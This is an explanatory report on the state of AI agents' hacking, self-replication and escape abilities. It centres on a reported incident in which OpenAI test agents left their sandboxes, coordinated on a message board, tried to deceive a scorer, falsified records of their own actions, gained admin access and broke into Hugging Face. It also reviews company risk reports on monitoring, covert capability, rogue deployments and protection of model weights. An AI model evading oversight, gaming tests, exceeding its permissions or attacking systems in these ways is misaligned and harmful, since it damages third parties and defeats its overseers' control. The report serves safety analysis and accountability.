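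The December range closed part of the gap because its network was hardened. Hardening removes weaknesses before an attack, whereas an active defender responds during one, for example by disconnecting a machine or resetting a stolen password. Success against a hardened network is strong evidence that removing the usual weaknesses will not stop these models, but it does not show how they would perform against a defender who changes the network during the attack.

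The ranges understate models' ability in one respect, because a model has to attack the network it is given. A real attacker can try thousands of organisations and concentrate on those with old software and nobody watching. AISI chose the weaknesses in its ranges because they are common in real networks, so the lack of defenders in the ranges matters less for these unmonitored targets.

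## Real attacks carried out by AI agents

Real organisations, unlike most test networks, have people who respond to intruders. In the earliest well-documented cases, people chose the targets and an AI agent did most of the hacking, but in July 2026 agents chose a target themselves.

### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The group lied to Claude about the purpose of the work.

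Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. People chose the targets, approved the main transitions, such as moving from exploring a network to exploiting it, and decided which data to take. They also had to catch Claude's mistakes, which included reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

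The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the work. It does not show how far Claude would have got alone, because the few decisions humans made may have been indispensable. The campaign is therefore good evidence that an agent could carry out most stages of an attack on a real network, but it does not refute the claim that models cannot attack without human direction. Nor is it evidence about whether models can copy themselves or survive on their own, since Claude ran on Anthropic's servers throughout and Anthropic could cut the group off by closing its accounts.

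*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes a second case, in which a single operator used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026 after recovering some of the attacker's materials. An operation of that size would previously have required a team, but a person still directed this one.

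### The test behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while they were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a secret called a flag proves that an exploit succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block customers' dangerous hacking requests, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and separate from one another.

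METR found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was comparable in scale to Sol, and its training had emphasised persistence and collaboration with other agents.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox for another way to pass.

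OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began to reply. By 26 May, agents were using the same server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they let it continue.

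The agents' heavy use of the server made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not realise the message board was significant.

### About 1,200 agents on a message board

Agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. The main board began that evening, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave a public request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

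The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to deceive the scorer. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version made no such check and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

Their efforts became quite organised. One agent with a large computing budget gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments from among agents whose budgets had nearly run out. These experiments would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but might help the group learn something about the scorer. The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small, successful tests of these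 methods.

The agents often failed to coordinate. They could ask others to hold off or veto a plan, but one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI and METR both describe agents sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, but neither describes a single plan that they all followed.

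### The break-in

On 9 July, agents took over a customer's test environment hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. Modal's own systems were not affected. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the board.

Early the next morning, the agents found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private information. Hundreds of them stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. With later arrivals, the total was about 700.

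OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They went from controlling one process on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the released software.

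The damage to customers was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's reading of their reasoning suggests that they were mainly interested in the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents could have several motives, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR used an AI system to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results in detail, so the numbers are approximate.

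Few of the agents that recognised the attack as outside their task refrained from joining it. One concluded that it was looking at malicious activity and did not take part. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

The attack shows that models can break into computer systems without human direction. People had told the agents to hack, but only in a test with assigned targets. The agents themselves chose to attack Hugging Face, a working company with its own security staff. They found previously unknown flaws in its systems and decided what to do next.

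The attack is limited evidence of what a single agent can do, because exposed credentials gave the agents a starting point that a more careful target might not have offered, and because hundreds of agents shared their discoveries. METR thinks the group reached some milestones in its wider work that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even given a long time. This is only weakly reassuring, because an attacker with enough compute could also run hundreds of agents.

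### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR suspects that some outside process killed the agents, but does not know what it was.

On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents and asked Modal to remove them from their outside base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted monitoring system with detecting the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse the attacker's records with commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

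Some of the agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Others went back to attacking OpenAI's package server and regained administrator access to it that day. Agents' responses to defenders removing their access have rarely been observed, but this case is weak evidence of how well they could resist, because the main coordinators had already stopped.

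OpenAI discovered the problem only when an alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and it began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A day later, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board.

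By 23 July, OpenAI had locked away the weights of that family of research models and reported that all work involving them had been shut down. Six days later, it found and shut down a version it had overlooked.

### Whether the models could have continued

The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack, while machines at Modal and Hugging Face carried out the agents' commands. Agents had installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that collected instructions and returned the results. The program could have kept checking for instructions after OpenAI stopped the agents, but it had no model to produce any.

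Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that any model weights left the company. OpenAI's technical report gives a long list of what the agents reached and took. The list does not include weights, but the report does not explicitly rule out their loss. The agents had so much access by 19 July that it is reasonable to ask whether any weights left. METR could not settle this because the extent of the security breach was outside the terms of its investigation.

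The incident is therefore not evidence of self-replication. The group grew from one agent to about 1,200, which would count as growth in Crawley and Tanaka's population equation because it includes agents recruited from elsewhere. But OpenAI had launched every recruit and was paying for their compute, so the agents did not have to obtain hardware or install a model on it.

It also isn't evidence that the models could have survived a shutdown. The closest thing to a test was the sudden loss of agents on 12 July, after which the attack on Hugging Face faded. Many agents also showed little interest in keeping themselves running, since they volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs.

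The agents' work outlasted them in some cases. After OpenAI wiped the message board on 6 July, new agents took about two days to build another by a different method. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Both groups recovered from a setback without human help. But OpenAI had started the new agents, so neither case shows that a population could recover after its operator turned every model off.

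The incident also does not quite fit Redwood Research's definition of a rogue deployment, because people at OpenAI knew the agents were running and had approved the tests, though not what the agents were doing. But about 1,200 agents spent days using the company's compute for their own projects, and OpenAI did not intervene. That makes it harder to assume that a developer would quickly notice a rogue deployment inside its own systems.

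### What the outside investigators could not examine

Three people carried out the independent investigation, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days, then extended this to six after they asked for more data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they saw came from that week in July.

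OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

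The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying but could not rule it out. The investigators also could not run the research model that had led the attack.

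The basic account of the break-in does not depend on OpenAI, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own logs and from records it recovered from the outside base. The numbers of agents and messages come from records that OpenAI supplied, and METR checked that these covered most of the activity on the board. METR's conclusions about motives are less certain, because they rely heavily on an AI system's summaries of what other AI systems had written.

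In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive conditions and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and suggested that the law should require this access for severe incidents.

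### Incidents at other organisations

After the Hugging Face attack, other developers and testers disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reported three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a much higher rate in its cyber tests, about 8 per cent of runs.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of the organisations or their models. A low rate is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since one successful attack shows that an attack is possible. Even rare behaviour will occur many times if developers run enough tests. At one incident in 47,000 runs, ten million runs would produce about 200 incidents.

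An incident counts against the claim that models cannot break into systems unaided only if an agent got past somebody's defences without a person directing it to that target. The institute's figures alone do not show that this happened.

Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also disclosed incidents, so the problem affected developers in more than one country. METR notes that improvised message boards also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. There is no public evidence that a model in any of these incidents kept running after its operator stopped it.

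### Poor containment or a new kind of attacker

Some people saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure of containment. A commenter on the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on a machine with no connection to the internet or other machines. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, was suspicious of how OpenAI had presented the incident. He told Straight Arrow that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

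OpenAI's own findings support part of this criticism. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that monitoring the company has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions.

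Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, stresses the attack's scale and the agents' cooperation. The investigation found large teams working on projects that lasted longer than any one agent's run, with some agents giving up their own chances of success to help the rest. Cotra had expected to find only a few agents that had broken out separately, perhaps leaving each other an occasional note. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

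Poor containment explains why the agents had the opportunity to attack, and the missing safeguards help to explain why so many of them did. Neither explains how they got through Hugging Face's defences, which OpenAI did not control. Even if OpenAI's carelessness was entirely to blame for the incident, the agents were still capable of the break-in.

Restoring the safeguards might also reduce the risk by less than a hundredfold, even if it made agents a hundred times less likely to try to compromise infrastructure. Suppose that one agent in 25 would try without the safeguards, and one in 2,500 with them. In a test with 25,000 agents, the number that tried would fall from 1,000 to 10. That would be a great improvement, and the remaining agents might never find each other. But the attack on Hugging Face spread because a few agents made discoveries and shared them, so even a small number could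 still be dangerous if they could communicate.

Responsibility for such an attack is also unsettled. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its creator's control, and asks why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law used against the worm's creator. Hutchins points out that the law requires a person to have hacked a system knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

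Better containment at AI companies would not stop people from deliberately launching similar attacks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone could run one of those open-weight models on their own hardware without a sandbox or monitoring.

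## Risk assessments by AI companies and independent evaluators

An AI company has to decide, based on tests and incidents, whether to keep using a model. Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports that give a single verdict on the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its verdict to "low" and was basing it less on its models' inability to survive outside the company and more on their inability to hide what they were doing.

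### From separate findings to one verdict

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed whether Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both. Anthropic used alignment tests, training records and the model's behaviour in early use by staff to judge whether the model would make an attempt. To judge whether an attempt would succeed, Anthropic considered the design and testing of its monitoring and security. Tests of the model's ability to act covertly counted towards both judgements.

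Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August made the method more formal. It separated misalignment that Anthropic already knew about from two unknown kinds, one that would show up in many situations and one that would appear only in particular circumstances. As the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains, Anthropic treats the risk from each kind as a product of three factors and adds the results:

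$$\text{risk} = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that this kind of misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The formula has no separate factor for ability, but a less capable model would have lower $H_i$ and $U_i$ because it would do less harm and get past fewer safeguards.

The most important limitation in the August argument is that models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many of the other claims depend on this one. Anthropic infers that plots are unlikely because it has observed none, and this inference works only if a plotting model would probably have been noticed.

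Anthropic reported in February that when Claude Opus 4.6 could not write out its reasoning, it solved about half of the maths problems that take a person around three minutes. This is some direct evidence for the claim, because a model that can do so little without writing would find it hard to plan a long operation without leaving a record. But Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was more reliable than earlier models at keeping things out of its written reasoning.

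The claims share the assumption that models cannot hide their actions, so multiplying the factors can make the risk look too small. Suppose there are three factors, each 0.1 if the assumption is true, which gives a product of 0.001. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the assumption is false, and each factor would then be 0.5, the average risk is about 0.007. This is seven times as high, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities.

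### Anthropic's case on self-exfiltration

Anthropic's reports consider several routes to catastrophe, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies its weights to an outside server and keeps running there. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave five reasons to think that Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, posed little risk of this kind. Anthropic rated how much reassurance each reason offered, and did the same for Mythos Preview in April.

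| Reason for reassurance | Opus 4.6, February | Mythos Preview, April |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would probably catch an attempt | Moderate | Weak |
| An escaped model could do only limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security protects the weights | Weak | Weak |
| The model would struggle to fund itself and keep running | Weak | Not listed |

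Even in February, the model's inability was a minor part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic thought that keeping an escaped model running undetected would take sustained, complex work "near or beyond the limits" of what Opus 4.6 could do. It also thought there was a substantial chance that a copy would run out of money or stop because of a technical error, even if nobody was looking for it. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's limits in almost the same words but did not list inability among its reasons.

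Anthropic also had less confidence in its monitoring by April. In February, it had argued that a model trying to escape would have to discuss the plan in its written reasoning and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. For Mythos Preview, it claimed only that the model would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt. Anthropic said the model's much stronger hacking skills made it better at working around restrictions.

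A model's inability to survive on its own would not stop criminals from stealing its weights after an escape. Anthropic reasons that an escaped model would have little chance of causing irreversible damage, and that catching a model in the act might reduce future risk by more than a successful escape would add. But it also points out that the outside server could have weaker security than its own, so criminals might steal the weights from there even if the model never managed to run.

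Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, yet put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic also lowered its rating of the model's lack of inclination to start a rogue deployment inside the company, from a moderate reason for reassurance in February to a weak one in April, because a model might start one just to get around a permission or a usage limit while finishing a task.

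### Why Anthropic raised its verdict in August

Anthropic's rating of alignment risk changed little until August. Its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated the risk "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text, and Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later it published the August report, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

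The main incident was the AI Security Institute's July test, in which agents acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that fell outside the intended scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. It thought its formal arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The change in rating is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had found a model able to escape.

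For most harms that the company could reverse, the August argument relies on repeated chances to catch the model. A misaligned model would probably have to try several times, some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and Anthropic would need to catch only one. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, they would notice at least one of 20 attempts 88 per cent of the time:

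$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

This argument is much weaker for self-exfiltration, because a single success could put the weights permanently beyond the company's control. If the model made only one attempt, the same monitors would have only a 10 per cent chance of catching it. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch or contain an escape. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future attempts. Thezvi also saw no reason to assume that an escape by "Model 2", a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally, would do little harm.

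Thezvi objects more broadly that Anthropic overestimates how much it would notice. Anthropic did not detect the three incidents it disclosed in July until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which that search missed and Anthropic found in August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, before Anthropic published its February report on that model.

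These incidents are only a partial test of the August argument, because the models may have had no reason to hide anything. The incidents took place in evaluations built by an outside partner, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious, which makes it less likely that Anthropic missed similar incidents. Even so, the lack of known incidents in February was weaker evidence than it seemed.

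The August report describes another failure of detection. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources, and the agent started helper agents that ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. One helper deleted a large number of other people's jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The helpers ran unnoticed until they broke something, even though they were not trying to hide, so a model's inability to hide is a weaker safeguard where nobody is monitoring it.

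### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first industry-wide assessment, published in May 2026, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

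METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, where means is close to capability and motive is close to propensity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

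An agent needs little skill to start small if an employee has already given it broad permissions. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents could use roughly as much compute as the employee they were working for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual checks. Their likely motive was to finish a task. In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5, but the account had no credit left. It noted that only its answers would be scored, and found a free alternative online. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

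The agents' technical skill was not the main obstacle to a larger deployment. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress. They did much worse on work that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. METR saw them give incoherent justifications and make mistakes that drew attention to what they were hiding. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling good plans for avoiding oversight from bad ones.

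This pattern fits how agents improve. On a coding problem, an agent can try something, see whether it works and try again. A rogue agent may discover that it has made a mistake only when somebody shuts it down, so it has fewer chances to learn from feedback.

Agents also showed poor judgement in business, a skill that matters for survival outside a company. In one experiment, Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible in four days, with $5,000 and internet access. It made nothing in any of four runs. In another, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

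At $5 to $8 an hour for two H100 processors, $5,000 would keep a small model running for about four to six weeks without any income. It would pay for a trillion-weight model on 25 H100s for only two or three days. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large model covering its own costs than against a small one surviving for a while. The experiment's four days were also a short time in which to start a business.

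METR's conclusion about robustness also depends on whether the company looks for the rogue agents. The Hugging Face attack showed that even a poorly hidden group can go uninvestigated for days.

METR expected agents to become much better at this within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The first assessment covers only models that companies had by mid-March, so it cannot support claims about December's models.

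### How companies protect the weights

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its models' weights, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. If a company allowed one gigabyte an hour to leave unnoticed, a 2,000-gigabyte model would take 83 days to copy:

$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ gigabytes}}{1 \text{ gigabyte per hour}} = 2{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 83 \text{ days}$$

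The limit gives the company time to notice but does not protect the weights if nobody investigates. Under the two-person rule, an agent that has taken over one employee's account would still have to persuade or deceive someone else.

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic and OpenAI required approval from two people, and that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. It knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Therefore, even if a model were found unable to steal its weights from Anthropic, an equally skilled model might be able to steal its own from another company.

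Even Anthropic's protections are meant to stop only criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as governments that can combine several unknown software flaws. It says no leading AI company can yet reliably stop such attackers. Anthropic also withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public report, so outsiders cannot tell how well those controls work.

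The exclusion matters more as models get better at hacking. An agent doing research inside an AI company already has some of an insider's access, and the strongest models can find and exploit unknown flaws. An agent with both that access and that skill could resemble the attackers the protections are not designed to stop. This may be why Anthropic counted the security of the weights as only a weak reason for reassurance in February and April.

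Unauthorised people can also use a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform and gained access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says that they did not reach the weights. It ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, which it could not have done if they had held a copy of the weights.

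### How replication stopped being a trigger for safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments first published in September 2023, included autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a checkpoint instead, so a model that reached it would need further evaluation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards.

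For the checkpoint, Anthropic (2026) refers in its history of the policy to a standard based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. These tasks are much easier to build and score than a test of whether a model can spread across the internet, but they do not show whether a model can earn money, find hardware or recover from a shutdown.

By February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, replication had no category of its own. The new policy introduced risk reports that cover sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, and self-exfiltration became one of the routes considered under sabotage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still relies on risk reports and a safety roadmap, and puts its notes on the older safety levels in an appendix.

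Anthropic says it concentrates on a few threats that have high potential damage, high likelihood and a clear role for AI. Its view that an escaped model could do only limited harm helps explain why replication was not among them. METR gave tests of rogue replication a lower priority in 2024 for similar reasons.

OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. Its original Preparedness Framework had counted the ability to survive and replicate as a sign of the highest level of model autonomy, a risk for which the company set safeguards. The revised framework made autonomous replication and adaptation a "research category", which means OpenAI studies these abilities but does not tie specific safeguards to them. This is because it thinks they could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for closer tracking, which include whether a risk is plausible and measurable.

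Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and keep copies of themselves running on rented hardware. In 2025 the company removed that threshold and added levels based on whether a model had enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. Like Anthropic, it had come to give more weight to a model's ability to escape oversight than to its ability to copy itself.

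Companies have good reason to stop using copying alone as a trigger. The Fudan and Palisade experiments show that modest open-weight models can copy themselves in easy conditions, and a threshold that such models could cross would be a poor measure of the danger from the strongest ones. But a fixed threshold also commits a company in advance. Without one, the company decides how serious an ability is after a model has acquired it, when delaying or restricting the model may be expensive.

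Critics raised this problem about the policy rewrite in general. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic describes the goals in its new roadmap as "no hard commitments", though it says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. In the later review of the August report, thezvi wrote that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because commitments are meant to bind them in such cases.

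### Saturated tests and staff judgement

A test can support the claim that models lack an ability only while they fail the test. By August, models were scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, and the company was less confident in its rating of that risk as "low". METR had a similar problem because the most capable models it examined could complete almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

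Once models pass such tests, companies have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It decided to write sabotage reports for its strongest models instead of relying only on those assessments.

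Some of that judgement comes from the company's employees. Anthropic has surveyed staff about whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and in its risk reports it relies on employees to notice strange behaviour when they start using a new model. Employees can readily see what a model does badly in daily work, but they are less likely to notice if it behaves well only when they are watching. They also have an interest in the company's success.

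### How independent the outside reviews are

Companies control much of what outside reviewers can see and publish. The four companies in METR's exercise could not veto the industry-wide report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

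Any company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing a draft. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it is. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

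Reviews of a single company's report can be even more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators after it had engaged them. A review based only on a company's report can find faults in the company's reasoning, but it cannot check whether the monitoring and security that the reasoning relies on work as described.

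## Forecasts that the next generation would have these capabilities

The people who judged that models lacked these abilities often expected later models to have them. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave no assurance that the next generation would lack them. Black and colleagues, who found no credible threat of self-replication in April 2025, added that models were "improving rapidly". Neither group named a year, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, already had.

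### Amodei's forecast from 2024

Amodei gave the dates in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein, which *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated* reproduces. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its own at level 2. Amodei said ASL-3 concerned the misuse of biology and cyber technology. ASL-4 would cover models that could greatly strengthen a state's military and, "on the autonomy side", models that were "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild". He thought ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" and ASL-4 "anywhere from 2025 to 2028".

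The phrase about surviving in the wild defined a future level, which a model could reach by coming close to that ability. This was therefore not a forecast that models would be spreading across the internet by 2028. Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4, and Amodei gave no probability for either date.

Amodei based the forecast on models having improved smoothly for years as developers added computing power and data. Amodei was "expecting by induction" that this would continue, and admitted to having no other evidence. A trend in general ability does not show when a particular skill will arrive, but Amodei did expect some skills to improve faster than others. Klein suggested that AI would improve faster at coding, where a program either runs or fails, than at real-world tasks with no clear right answer, and Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance "substantially faster".

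That part has proved largely accurate. By 2026, METR was finding that agents did well on tasks where they could easily check their progress, but were weak at stealth and at anticipating opponents.

### What extending a trend assumes

Forecasters can extend a measured trend, as Amodei did, or rely on expert judgement about things nobody has measured. The experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research shows how much extending a trend depends on the measurement. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got a working copy of a model onto another machine in 6 per cent of runs. The rate was 16 per cent for Opus 4.5 in November and 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

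A straight line through the first two results would have badly underestimated the third. The success rate had risen by 10 percentage points in six months, so the line would have reached about 21 per cent by February. A line through the last two results reaches an impossible 146 per cent by May. An S-shaped curve avoids that problem, but nobody can tell from two early results when the steep part will begin.

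OpenAI's models improved with even less warning. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of the runs it did not refuse, which makes a true success rate above about 3.5 per cent unlikely. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 33 per cent. Even when repeated failures are good evidence that one model lacks a capability, they can be almost no evidence about its successor.

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent also says little about defended targets. A run needed two things to go right:

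$$P(\text{working copy}) = P(\text{break-in}) \times P(\text{working copy} \mid \text{break-in})$$

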